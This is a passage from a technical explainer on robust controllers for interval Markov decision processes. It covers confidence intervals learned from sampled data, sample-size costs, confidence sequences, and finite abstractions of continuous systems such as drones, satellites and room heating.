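| Shuttle | 3,200 to 7,200 | 1 to 6 million |

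Both algorithms handled all the models, on a computing cluster with eight processors and 64 GB of memory per job. The qualitative analysis took little time, and most of the running time went into computing the probabilities. Running time depended on the task as well as the size of the model. Reaching the goal was quick, while reaching it, staying there forever and never entering a deadlock was among the slowest tasks. On a model with 1,600 states and the task of visiting the goal infinitely often, improving nature's strategy took about five rounds. Value iteration needed more rounds but less time for each, so the total times were similar, and both algorithms produced the same values.

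The tests also included tasks of the form "if some things keep happening, others must too", which engineers use for systems that react to their surroundings. In one, the drone must reach its goal infinitely often if it returns to its starting region infinitely often and is not stuck in a deadlock forever. Such formulas need care, because a controller can also satisfy this one by never returning to the starting region.

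Bahmani and colleagues checked that every benchmark model was graph-preserving before they ran the algorithms, so the experiments show that temporal-logic tasks are practical on large models of that kind. The experiments do not test the harder case with zero lower bounds. The paper gives complexity results for that case but no measured running times.

### Several objectives at once

A designer can join several requirements into one formula with "and". The product then gives the probability that a single run meets all of them. But sometimes each requirement has its own threshold. For example, the probability of delivering a parcel may have to be at least 0.9, and the probability of not hitting anyone at least 0.99.

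Checking a given controller against separate thresholds is no harder than before. Each guarantee must hold for every MDP in the set, so one can compute each objective's worst case separately, even if the worst-case MDP differs between objectives.

Finding a controller is harder, because there is no longer a single number to maximise in each state. The controller may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose action $a$ reaches goal 1 and action $b$ reaches goal 2, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and a run ends after one attempt. If the designer wants each goal to be reached with a probability of at least 0.3, always choosing the same action fails because it never reaches the other goal. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees each goal a probability of at least $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

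The target values in Monir and Soudjani's method suit a designer whose requirements are already fixed. The full trade-off curve is more useful to a designer who still has to decide how much success to give up for safety, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

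## Learning the intervals from data

Every guarantee so far depends on the true probabilities lying within the intervals. In the drone example, the operator stated the bounds. If the bounds come from test flights instead, a lucky series of flights could put an interval entirely above the true probability. No amount of data rules this out, but the operator can limit the chance of it and state that limit with the guarantee.

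### From counts to a guarantee

Suppose the operator simulates route $a$, route $b$ and the leg from the off-course state 500 times each. For each state and action, the operator counts the samples, $N$, and the times each next state occurred, $k$, then estimates each transition probability as the observed frequency $\hat p = k/N$. Records of whole flights would work equally well, because the Markov property lets the operator split each flight into single steps and pool them.

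The next step is to put a margin around each estimate. The most common choice is Hoeffding's inequality, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963. It gives the interval

$$[\hat p - c,\; \hat p + c], \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The interval contains the true probability with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$. This confidence concerns the data. If the operator repeated the whole series of 500 flights many times, at most a share $\delta$ of the resulting intervals would miss the true value.

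The drone's model has eight intervals, and the guarantee needs all of them to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. An operator who wants 95% confidence overall therefore has an error budget of 0.05 to divide among the intervals, which allows $0.05/8 = 0.00625$ for each. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the budget over all transitions in this way before using the intervals to restrict a learning agent. For the drone, the half-width $c$ is 0.076:

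| State and action | Goal | Off course | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, route $a$ | 400: [0.724, 0.876] | 50: [0.024, 0.176] | 50: [0.024, 0.176] |
| $s_0$, route $b$ | 325: [0.574, 0.726] | 150: [0.224, 0.376] | 25: [0, 0.126] |
| off course, fly on | 325: [0.574, 0.726] | – | 175: [0.274, 0.426] |

The sorting method gives a worst-case success probability of 0.78 for route $a$ and 0.75 for route $b$. The robust controller switches to route $a$ because the operator now knows at least as much about it as about route $b$.

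With at least 95% confidence, the true MDP belongs to the set that the learned interval MDP represents. Whenever it does, no controller's worst-case value exceeds its true value. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) point out in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that this includes the robust controller computed from the same data. Picking the best-looking controller usually requires a statistical correction, but none is needed here because the bound holds for every controller at once whenever all the intervals are correct.

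The operator can state with 95% confidence that route $a$ succeeds with probability at least 0.78. The 0.78 bounds the chance of success on one flight, and the 95% is the confidence that the data support that bound. Both refer to the system that produced the data, here the simulator.

If the data contain no sample of some action, Schnitzer and colleagues give all its transitions the interval [0, 1]. In the worst case that action may lead straight to a crash, so a robust controller avoids it if a better action is available.

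### The cost in samples

Realistic models have many more transitions. With 1,000 unknown transitions and 95% confidence overall, each interval gets an error probability of 0.00005, and Hoeffding's inequality gives these half-widths:

| Samples of the state-action pair | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 |
| 53,000 | 0.010 |

Halving the width takes four times as much data. If the 1,000 transitions belong to 250 state-action pairs, a half-width of 0.01 everywhere takes about 53,000 samples of each pair, or about 13 million in total. Sampling can take far more runs than that if every run has to begin in the initial state. If only one run in a thousand reaches a particular state, collecting 53,000 samples of a single action there takes about 53 million runs.

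The size of the model and the confidence level matter much less, because they enter the formula through a logarithm. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% overall confidence, a model with a thousand transitions needs about 53,000 samples per pair, and a model with a million needs about 88,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% in the smaller model increases the number to about 73,000.

Narrow intervals do not always give a tight guarantee. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues warn that estimation errors may accumulate along a path. Suppose a robot must pass through 20 doors in a row and succeeds at each with probability 0.99, so it completes the route with probability 0.82. If the estimates are exactly right and each interval has a half-width of 0.01, the worst-case probability at each door is 0.98, and the guarantee for the whole route is only 0.67.

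### Better intervals for rare events

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any bounded quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that each sample here is a yes or no. It gives the same half-width for an event with frequency 0.001 as for one with frequency 0.5, although the observed frequency of the rare event varies much less.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, works directly with the distribution of such counts. Its lower end is the probability at which $k$ or more occurrences in $N$ samples would have a chance of only $\delta/2$. Its upper end is the probability at which $k$ or fewer would have that chance. In formulas, the interval is

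$$\big[\,B^{-1}(\delta/2;\; k,\; N-k+1),\;\; B^{-1}(1-\delta/2;\; k+1,\; N-k)\,\big],$$

where $B^{-1}(x; a, b)$ is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $x$. Most statistical software can compute it. The lower end is 0 if the event never occurred, and the upper end is 1 if it always did. For an event that never occurred, the upper end solves $(1-p)^N = \delta/2$, which gives

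$$\overline p = 1 - (\delta/2)^{1/N}.$$

With the same error probability of 0.00005 per interval, the two methods compare as follows:

| Crashes observed | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | [0, 0.073] | [0, 0.0105] |
| 0 in 10,000 | [0, 0.023] | [0, 0.0011] |
| 10 in 10,000 | [0, 0.024] | [0.0002, 0.0030] |
| 500 in 1,000 | [0.427, 0.573] | [0.436, 0.564] |

To show that a crash has a probability of at most 0.01, an operator needs about 1,055 samples without a crash under Clopper–Pearson and about 53,000 under Hoeffding. For the robot with 20 doors, Clopper–Pearson raises the guarantee from 0.67 to about 0.79 with the same data. Safety problems often involve rare failures, so the choice of formula can matter as much as a large increase in testing.

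Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the available methods in *What Are the Odds?* and found Clopper–Pearson tightest for probabilities near 0 or 1, and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval slightly better near 0.5. They warn against several popular textbook intervals, including the uncorrected Wilson interval. These intervals reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible true probabilities, so they may fall short of it for the actual one. A region around the whole distribution, as used in MBIE and UCRL2, does provide a guarantee but needs too much data when an action has many possible outcomes.

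The structure of the model can also reduce the number of intervals that share the error budget. An action with one possible outcome needs no interval, and an action with two needs only one because the second probability is 1 minus the first, so the drone needs seven intervals instead of eight. If the task is to reach a goal, the probabilities inside an end component don't matter either, because all its states have the same value. With these reductions and the better intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues cut the number of samples needed by a factor of up to about 100.

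### Transitions that never appear in the data

After 10,000 samples without a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability is 0.0011. More data would lower the bound, but never to zero. If the task has a deadline, the remaining uncertainty is usually tolerable. For example, taking the action ten times adds at most about one percentage point to the risk.

Without a deadline, one missing transition can change a value from 0 to 1. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. If heads is possible at all, the probability that it eventually comes up is 1, and otherwise it is 0. No finite run of tails can show whether heads is possible. A missing transition might also lead to a state that the model doesn't contain.

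The designer has to supply some knowledge that the data cannot. One option is to assume that the graph is known, meaning which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. For instance, the drone's operator knows that route $b$ can end only at the goal, off course or in a crash. The operator can then raise a lower bound of zero to a small positive number $\epsilon$, which makes the intervals graph-preserving. This also assumes that the true probability is at least $\epsilon$. If route $b$ crashes less often than that, the true MDP lies outside the set.

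The other option is to assume a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every transition that exists. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, a given transition stays unseen in 1,000 samples with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A program can also add up the lower bounds of the outcomes it has seen. Once the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, no other outcome is possible. Either check uses part of the error budget, and a smaller $p_{\min}$ requires more samples. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 10 million samples of each action.

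Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. In chemistry, bounds on reaction rates are often known, which gives a minimum probability. For a machine with uncertain error rates, Kueffner and colleagues note that a minimum may be hard to justify, but engineers can often list the possible faults.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents the first practical algorithm for tasks without a deadline that needs to know only a minimum transition probability. An earlier algorithm with the same assumption could take longer than the age of the universe to make its first update, even on a system with 12 states. The new algorithm counts transitions and puts a confidence interval on each transition's probability, which often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It can also use the number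 of possible outcomes of each action, a weaker assumption than knowing the graph, because the list of outcomes is complete once that many have appeared in the data.

### Looking at the data more than once

Operators usually run some tests, compute the guarantee, and run more tests if the bounds are too far apart, rather than fixing the number of samples in advance. This loop is common in statistical model checking, which infers properties of a system from simulated runs.

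Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee their stated confidence only when the sample size is chosen beforehand. If someone computes an interval after 100 samples and again after 200, each with a 5% error probability, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Stopping as soon as the bounds look tight enough makes this worse, because they may look tight as a result of misleading data.

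Checking the intervals indefinitely as data accumulate can make an error certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed frequency and the true probability eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt N$. Kueffner and colleagues use this to prove that, for some true probabilities and small enough $\delta$, intervals of the usual width will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point.

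They found this mistake in the correctness proofs of several published methods, but they could not reliably make an existing program that uses Hoeffding's inequality fail, because its intervals are so wide. The mistake matters more as tighter intervals such as Clopper–Pearson come into use.

A simple fix is to spread the error budget over the looks as well, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on, as Ashok and colleagues did. The total never exceeds the budget, but the timing of the looks matters. If the operator looks after every 100 samples, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval never falls below 0.059, because each look's smaller share of the budget cancels the benefit of the extra data. If the number of samples doubles between looks, the intervals shrink to a point.

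Confidence sequences, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, solve the problem more directly. An ordinary interval $I_N$ satisfies the first of these conditions, and a confidence sequence satisfies the second, stronger one:

$$\text{for every } N:\; \Pr[\,p \in I_N\,] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad\qquad \Pr[\,p \in I_N \text{ for every } N\,] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The second condition lets the operator look after every sample and stop at any time for any reason.

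One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a candidate value $q$ for the true probability. Before sample $i$, the gambler uses the earlier samples to predict a probability $u_i$. If $x_i$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the capital after $N$ samples is

$$M_N(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u_i^{x_i}(1-u_i)^{1-x_i}}{q^{x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}.$$

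The capital grows when the gambler's predictions fit the data better than $q$ does. If $q$ is the true probability, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval therefore consists of all values of $q$ for which the capital has not yet reached $1/\delta$.

For an event that never occurs, one standard prediction rule, $u_i = 1/(i+1)$, gives a capital of $1/\big((N+1)(1-q)^N\big)$. With an error probability of 0.00005, the upper bound is 0.017 after 1,000 samples and 0.0019 after 10,000. These bounds hold even if we look at the data at any time, yet they are less than twice the Clopper–Pearson bounds for a single planned look, which were 0.0105 and 0.0011.

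Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on benchmark models and counted the samples that each needed to find the best success probability to a given precision. Their most efficient method, the value test, applies the betting idea to the whole distribution of next states. It directly bounds the average next value that value iteration needs, without computing an interval for each transition. The table shows how many samples a method needed relative to the best method on each model, averaged over the models:

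| Method | Relative number of samples |
|---|---|
| Value test, interleaved | 1.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson with halving budget, interleaved | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson with halving budget, in rounds | 19 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 50 |

"Interleaved" means that the program updates its values while samples arrive and steers the next runs towards the actions that look best. The older approach collects a full round of runs before it solves the model again. Since the second and third methods use the same kind of interval, much of the saving seems to come from interleaving rather than from the confidence sequences. Both interleaved methods rely on a guarantee that still holds when the data are checked repeatedly.

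### Updating intervals without a confidence level

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, take a different approach, which needs less data but has no error budget. Each transition starts with a prior interval $[l, u]$ and a strength $n$, which states how many samples the prior is worth. After $N$ new samples, $k$ of which show the transition, the new interval is

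$$\Big[\,\frac{n\,l + k}{n+N},\;\; \frac{n\,u + k}{n+N}\,\Big],$$

and the strength rises to $n+N$. If a transition starts at [0.0001, 0.9999] with strength 10 and occurs in 80 of 100 samples, its interval becomes [0.73, 0.82]. A single Hoeffding interval with 95% confidence would be [0.66, 0.94].

The full method keeps two strengths, such as 5 and 10. It uses the higher one when the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the lower one when they conflict, which gives conflicting data more weight. A conflict can also widen an interval. The operator can stop at any time and compute a robust controller from the current intervals. The method collects data by following an optimistic controller, for the same reason that MBIE does.

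These intervals shrink like $1/N$, but the random error of a frequency shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$, so the intervals become too narrow for the amount of data. If the true probability in the example is 0.8 and all the data arrive in one batch, the interval contains it about 63% of the time after 100 samples but only about 9% of the time after 10,000. The misses are small by then, typically a few thousandths, and the intervals do converge to the true probability. But no confidence level applies to the guarantee computed from finite data. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also acknowledges this, but describes the method as tighter in practice and sound in experiments.

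Suilen and colleagues compared interval updating against Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and a modified UCRL2 that outputs robust controllers. They used six problems and repeated each 100 times. The problems included a slippery grid with traps, a simplified aircraft collision problem, a choice among 99 actions with different success rates, and a chain of 30 states in which a failed step sends the agent back to the start.

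Interval updating found an optimal controller first on every problem, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both methods recovered from bad early estimates within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 took more than 100,000. Point estimates often overestimated the performance of the resulting controller, whereas the three interval methods usually underestimated it.

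An error in the paper's formula for Hoeffding intervals weakens its comparison with them. The formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, but the guarantee requires dividing the error probability instead. If the program follows the formula, its Hoeffding intervals were far too narrow, and correct ones would probably have needed more data.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which compared both kinds of interval for restricting a learning agent. Only the Hoeffding intervals had a guarantee from finite data, but they sometimes stayed too wide to show that any action was safe enough. Brorholt and colleagues made interval updating their default.

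### When the environment changes

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution, so its confidence level loses its meaning when the environment drifts.

Interval updating can adapt if the designer caps the strength, which limits how far old data can outweigh new data. Suppose both ends of an interval are close to 0.95 after 10,000 samples, and the true probability then drops to 0.05. Without a cap, another 100 samples move the interval only to about 0.94. With the strength capped at 100, they move it to about 0.5, and the next 100 move it to about 0.28. A lower cap speeds up adaptation but makes the intervals less precise while the environment stays the same.

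Suilen and colleagues tested this on the chain by swapping the probabilities of its actions after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. They left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee for those intervals would no longer apply. Of the remaining methods, only interval updating found the optimal controller both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. The agent also had to take some actions at random to discover that another action had improved.

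The adapted intervals still have no confidence level, and while the estimates are adjusting to a change in the probabilities, the computed worst case may be better than the true performance. Kueffner and colleagues list extending their methods to changing probabilities as future work.

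## Deriving the intervals from a continuous physical model

Counting transitions works only if the system keeps returning to the same states, and a drone almost never does because its position and speed vary continuously. The designer can instead build an abstraction, a finite interval MDP whose guarantees carry over to the continuous system. Bahmani and colleagues tested temporal-logic tasks on drone and shuttle models of this kind.

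### From cells to intervals

The physical model describes the system in time steps of fixed length. The next state depends on the current state $x_k$, the control input $u_k$, such as a thrust, and a random disturbance $w_k$, such as a gust:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

The abstraction takes four steps:

1. Choose a bounded region of the state space and divide it into cells, each of which becomes one state of the interval MDP. The cell boundaries follow the edges of the goal and of the unsafe areas, so no cell is partly goal or partly unsafe.
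2. Add one state for everything outside the region. The model never leaves this state, and entering it counts as failure.
3. Choose a finite set of abstract actions, each with a rule that turns it into a control input $u_a(x)$.
4. For each cell $s$, action $a$ and next cell $s'$, bound the probability of landing in $s'$ from anywhere in $s$.

In symbols, the tightest bounds are

$$\underline P(s,a,s') = \min_{x \in s} \Pr\big[f(x,u_a(x),w) \in s'\big], \qquad \overline P(s,a,s') = \max_{x \in s} \Pr\big[f(x,u_a(x),w) \in s'\big].$$

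As with merged states in a large MDP, these intervals are needed even if the designer knows the dynamics and the noise perfectly, because the finite model does not record the system's position inside its cell.

### A robot on a three-metre track

Suppose a robot moves along a 3-metre track, which the designer divides into three one-metre cells, A, B and C. The robot has to reach C within two steps without running off the end. Its only action moves it 1 metre to the right, plus a random error uniformly distributed between −0.75 and 0.75 metres.

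From the left end of A, the robot lands between 0.25 and 1.75 metres, so it ends up in A or B with probability 0.5 each. From the middle of A, it lands in B with probability 2/3 and in A or C with probability 1/6 each. From the right end of A, it lands in B or C with probability 0.5 each. The same calculation for every starting point gives these intervals:

| Push from | A | B | C | Off the track |
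|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.67] | [0, 0.5] | 0 |
| B | 0 | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.67] | [0, 0.5] |

With one step left, a push from B reaches C with probability at least 0.5, while a push from A may have no chance of reaching it. With two steps left, the worst distribution from A puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B, so the guaranteed probability of reaching C from A is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

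The robot does much better, succeeding with probability 0.65 from the middle of A and 0.44 even from the left end. If it is still in A after the first push, it has moved at least 0.25 metres. The finite model does not account for this movement, so nature can put the robot back at the left end, from which a second push cannot reach C.

### Why the guarantee carries over

To run the finite controller on the real system, a program measures the state, looks up its cell and applies the input for the chosen action. Wherever the system is inside the cell, its true probabilities of landing in the other cells lie within the intervals. The real system therefore behaves like one of the natures included in the worst case, so its success probability is at least the worst-case value.

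*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) states this result for any task that depends only on which labelled areas the system visits and in what order. The argument requires the dynamic reading of uncertainty, as it would for any merged state.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. A worst-case value that is too low does not show that the real system would fail. A low best-case value does not show that the task is impossible either, since a controller using inputs that the finite model leaves out might still succeed.

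### Aiming at a target

How much an abstraction loses depends on how the designer defines the actions. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, give each action a target point $d_a$ instead of a fixed input. The controller uses the exact state to compute the input that would bring the system precisely to the target if there were no noise. The action is available in a cell only if such an input exists for every point in the cell. The next state is then

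$$x_{k+1} = d_a + w_k.$$

The starting point has dropped out, so every point in the cell has the same transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot on the track can push itself by up to 1.5 metres and aims at the centre of the next cell. It then lands in A, B or C with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, wherever in A it starts. Its chance of reaching C within two steps is exactly 23/36, or about 0.64, whereas the fixed push guarantees only a chance of at least 0.25.

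This method needs linear dynamics and enough inputs to steer every coordinate. A drone that controls only its acceleration cannot choose its next position and its next speed independently. Badings and colleagues solve this by treating two time steps as one, so that the drone has two inputs for its two coordinates.

An action can also stand for a set of inputs. Riccardi and colleagues compute intervals that hold for every input in the set, so the controller can pick any of them, such as the one that uses the least energy at that moment, and keep the guarantee. In their experiments, this improved performance but slightly lowered the guaranteed probability.

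### Known dynamics, unknown noise

Badings and colleagues assume that the dynamics are linear and exactly known, and that the noise distribution is unknown but stays the same over time. They need only a set of recorded noise values, which they can reuse for every action. Adding these values to an action's target gives a sample of next states, and the number that land in each cell gives an interval for the probability of reaching that cell.

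The robot on the track needs only three such intervals, because every target is a cell centre and only the landing cell's offset from the target matters. If 1,000 recordings fall into the three offsets in the true proportions, Hoeffding intervals with 95% overall confidence lower the guarantee from 0.64 to 0.55. This assumes that the noise cannot carry the robot past a neighbouring cell.

The 2023 paper uses intervals from scenario optimisation, a theory of decisions based on random samples. Its formulas work out to be the Clopper–Pearson bounds with the error probability divided by the number of samples, so the plain Clopper–Pearson intervals in later papers are slightly narrower. The main benchmarks were:

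| Benchmark | Coordinates | Cells | Noise samples | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 25 to 12,800 | 9 to 24 million |
| Satellite rendezvous | 6 | 158,125 | 3,200 | 339 million |
| Heating for two rooms | 4 | 35,721 | 25 to 12,800 | up to about 200 million |

The drone has to reach a goal among obstacles within 64 steps, with a required success probability of 0.75. With 3,200 or more samples, the guaranteed probability met this requirement. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, the drone succeeded at least as often as the interval MDP guaranteed. An ordinary MDP built from point estimates of the same samples predicted a far higher success probability than its controller achieved. The controller took a short, narrow passage in weak turbulence and a longer, safer route in strong turbulence.

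In the satellite benchmark, one satellite has to dock with another without hitting a third. The controller had a guaranteed success probability of 0.56 and succeeded in simulation at a rate of 0.74. Both numbers are low because Badings and colleagues deliberately chose strong noise.

For the heating problem, they compared their sampling method with StocHy, a program that also builds interval MDPs but requires the noise distribution to be known. On a simpler version of the problem, the two gave similar guarantees, though StocHy's were slightly better for starting temperatures near the edge of the modelled range. StocHy took 45 minutes and the sampling method took 3 to 9 seconds.

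The satellite's guarantee has an overall confidence of 95%. With 158,125 actions and as many cells, its model could have required 25 billion separate intervals, but on a regular grid only the offsets matter, which leaves about 6.4 million. Dividing the remaining 5% among them allows each interval an error probability of $7.9 \times 10^{-9}$. For the drone, Badings and colleagues set the error probability of each interval to 0.01. Over thousands of intervals, these probabilities can add up to more than 1, so the union bound gives no confidence level for the drone's model as a whole. The evidence that the drone's guarantees hold comes from the simulations.

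Another statistical weakness is that the method assigns probability zero to a transition if no samples landed in the corresponding cell. As with crashes that never appear in test flights, the data cannot justify an upper bound of zero. With the satellite's settings, the upper bound for each such cell would be about 0.0085. The 95% figure therefore depends on the extra assumption that transitions missing from the data are impossible.

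### Uncertain parameters

Assuming that the dynamics are known is a strong assumption even for a simple machine, because its mass or friction may be uncertain. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) allows such parameters to take any value within known limits, and again assumes that the noise distribution is unknown.

Each noise sample then gives a small box of possible next states instead of a single point. To bound the probability of landing in a cell, the method counts the boxes that lie entirely inside the cell for the lower bound and the boxes that touch it for the upper bound.

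Suppose the robot's pushes may be up to 10% stronger or weaker than intended. A push of at most 1.5 metres can then miss by up to 0.15 metres, so each box is 0.3 metres wide. When the robot aims at B from A, the probability of landing in B changes from exactly 2/3 to the interval [0.47, 0.87]. Measuring the motor's strength would narrow this interval, but collecting more samples would not.

Badings and colleagues tested the method on a drone whose mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They divided position and speed into 480 cells and used 20,000 noise samples, and the model took about 3 seconds to solve. They set the random noise almost to zero so that any failure would come from the uncertain mass. The simulated success probability was at least as high as the guaranteed one for every starting state, even for masses well outside the assumed limits. A controller designed for a mass of exactly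 1 kg fell short of its guarantee in 6% of the starting states when the mass was at the edge of the range.

### Unknown dynamics

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues do not use known equations. Their data are triples of a state, an input and the next state, with no separate record of the noise. They still need a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that two states at distance $d$ lead to next states at most $L \cdot d$ apart under the same input and noise. A second constant similarly bounds the effect of differences between inputs.

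With this constant, one observed transition gives information about the whole cell. If the system went from $x$ to $x^+$, the same noise would have taken it from any other point in the cell to a point whose distance from $x^+$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the two starting points. The method draws a box of that size around $x^+$ and counts boxes as before.

These boxes can be large. On the track with the fixed push, $L = 1$, and a sample from the middle of a cell gives a box 1 metre wide, while samples from anywhere else give wider ones. Almost no box fits inside a cell, so the lower bounds are zero and the guarantee is useless.

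Nazeri and colleagues get smaller boxes without a larger model by dividing each cell into pieces called voxels. They compute intervals for each voxel and give the cell the lowest lower bound and highest upper bound among them. The controller may use a different input in each voxel, so it can correct for its position inside the cell, much as it does when aiming at a target.

Their test problem is a car that has to reach a parking place in a small maze. The guarantees were vacuous with one voxel per cell but useful with 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 voxels per cell. The finest version used 200 million simulated transitions, or about 1,300 for each voxel and input. The resulting model had only 144 cells and 8,199 transitions, and took 72 minutes to build and less than a second to solve. The overall confidence was 95%, and the guaranteed probability varied with the starting cell. As a check, they plotted 100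 simulated drives, which illustrate the controller's behaviour but are too few to test the guaranteed probabilities closely.

The guarantee depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant. If that value is too low, the boxes are too small and the intervals may miss the true probabilities, however many samples there are. An overestimate preserves the guarantee but makes the boxes larger.

Zhang and Soudjani estimate this constant from data as well. Their method is non-parametric, meaning that it does not assume any particular formula for the dynamics or the noise. It places a smooth bump on every observed transition and adds the bumps up to estimate how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. They prove that the errors in both the transition probabilities and the Lipschitz constant shrink in proportion to

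$$n^{-1/(3+d)}$$

for $n$ samples and $d$ coordinates. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data with two coordinates and 512 times as much with six. The result is also asymptotic: it describes what happens as the data grow without limit, whereas Nazeri and colleagues' 95% applies to the data actually collected. A designer who can defend a value for the Lipschitz constant gets the stronger guarantee.

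### Which cells to split

If a guarantee is too low, smaller cells may raise it. Splitting every cell takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to look first at the gap between each cell's worst-case and best-case values. A wide gap means the outcome depends heavily on something the model does not specify, such as the position inside the cell.

For the robot with the fixed push and two steps left, success from A has a probability between 0.25 and 0.83, and success from B between 0.50 and 0.89. The gap is wider at A. Splitting A into halves gives the following values:

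| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| A before the split | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Left half of A | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Right half of A | 0.53 | 0.83 |

One extra cell doubles the guarantee for a robot that starts in the right half. Splitting B instead would leave the guarantee from A at 0.25.

The gap is only a rough guide to which cells to split, because a cell's values also depend on the cells that come after it. A wide gap at one cell can be due to wide intervals several steps later. The gap may also come from a lack of data, and splitting the cell can then widen the gap if the new cells have to divide the old cell's samples among them.

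Badings and colleagues' 2023 method aims at targets, so the position inside a cell does not widen its intervals. As long as the required probability lies between the worst-case and best-case values, the method increases the number of noise samples and computes new intervals. In the drone benchmark, the number of samples doubled each time.

In this kind of model, an action is available only if the system can reach the action's target from every point in the cell. Smaller cells meet this condition more easily, so they also give the controller more actions to choose from. In a heating benchmark from *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, increasing the number of cells per room from 375 to 7,000 raised the guaranteed probabilities and increased the running time from 5.6 seconds to 8 minutes.

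### The growth of the state space

With $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ coordinates, the model has $\kappa^n$ cells. At 30 cells per coordinate, a model of position and speed has 900 cells for movement along a line, 810,000 for movement in a plane, and 729 million for movement in space. The number of transitions can grow with the square of the number of cells. In the satellite benchmark, the model had 339 million transitions even though four of the six coordinates had only five cells each.

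Badings and colleagues reduce the memory needed for the satellite model by merging next states with similar values. For tasks with a deadline, the program works backwards from the last step. At each step it groups cells whose guaranteed success probabilities fall into the same narrow band, such as one percentage point, and gives the whole group the lowest one. The guarantee stays valid but may be slightly lower. With 20,000 noise samples, the ordinary model had 560 million transitions and did not fit into 64 GB of memory. The merged models had up to about 63 million transitions at the steps reported, and the program could solve them.

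Another option is to divide the system into parts that affect each other only weakly. The heating benchmark in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* has five rooms, each with a room temperature and a radiator temperature, so a single grid would need ten coordinates. Badings and colleagues instead build a two-coordinate model for each room and treat the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance within fixed limits. These limits follow from the task, since neighbouring rooms differ by at most 5 °C as long as every room stays between 18.5 and 23.5 °C. Computation then grows in proportion to the number of rooms. Without this division, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exceeded the available memory. The resulting guarantee is more pessimistic, because it allows for the worst possible neighbouring temperatures at every step. The division would also work poorly for coordinates that depend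 strongly on each other, such as a drone's tilt and its sideways speed.

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, keep one grid but store its transitions more compactly. They assume that the noise affects each coordinate independently. The probability of landing in a given cell of a two-dimensional grid is then the probability of landing in its column times the probability of landing in its row. The model needs bounds only for the rows and columns, not for every cell. For each action, this reduces the number of stored bounds from

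$$2\kappa^{2n} \quad\text{to}\quad 2n\kappa^{n+1}.$$

The guarantees improve too. Fewer intervals share the error budget, so each can be narrower. A box around an observed next state also has to fit inside a row or a column, but no longer inside both at once. Like the 2025 method, this one works with unknown dynamics and known Lipschitz constants. With 25,000 samples for each cell and action, and 95% overall confidence, the two methods compare as follows:

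| System | Coordinates | Cells | Guaranteed success, 2025 method | Guaranteed success, factored | Memory, 2025 method | Memory, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2,601 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 32 MB | 11 MB |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 162 MB | 35 MB |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 88.8% | 90.2% | 369 MB | 140 MB |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
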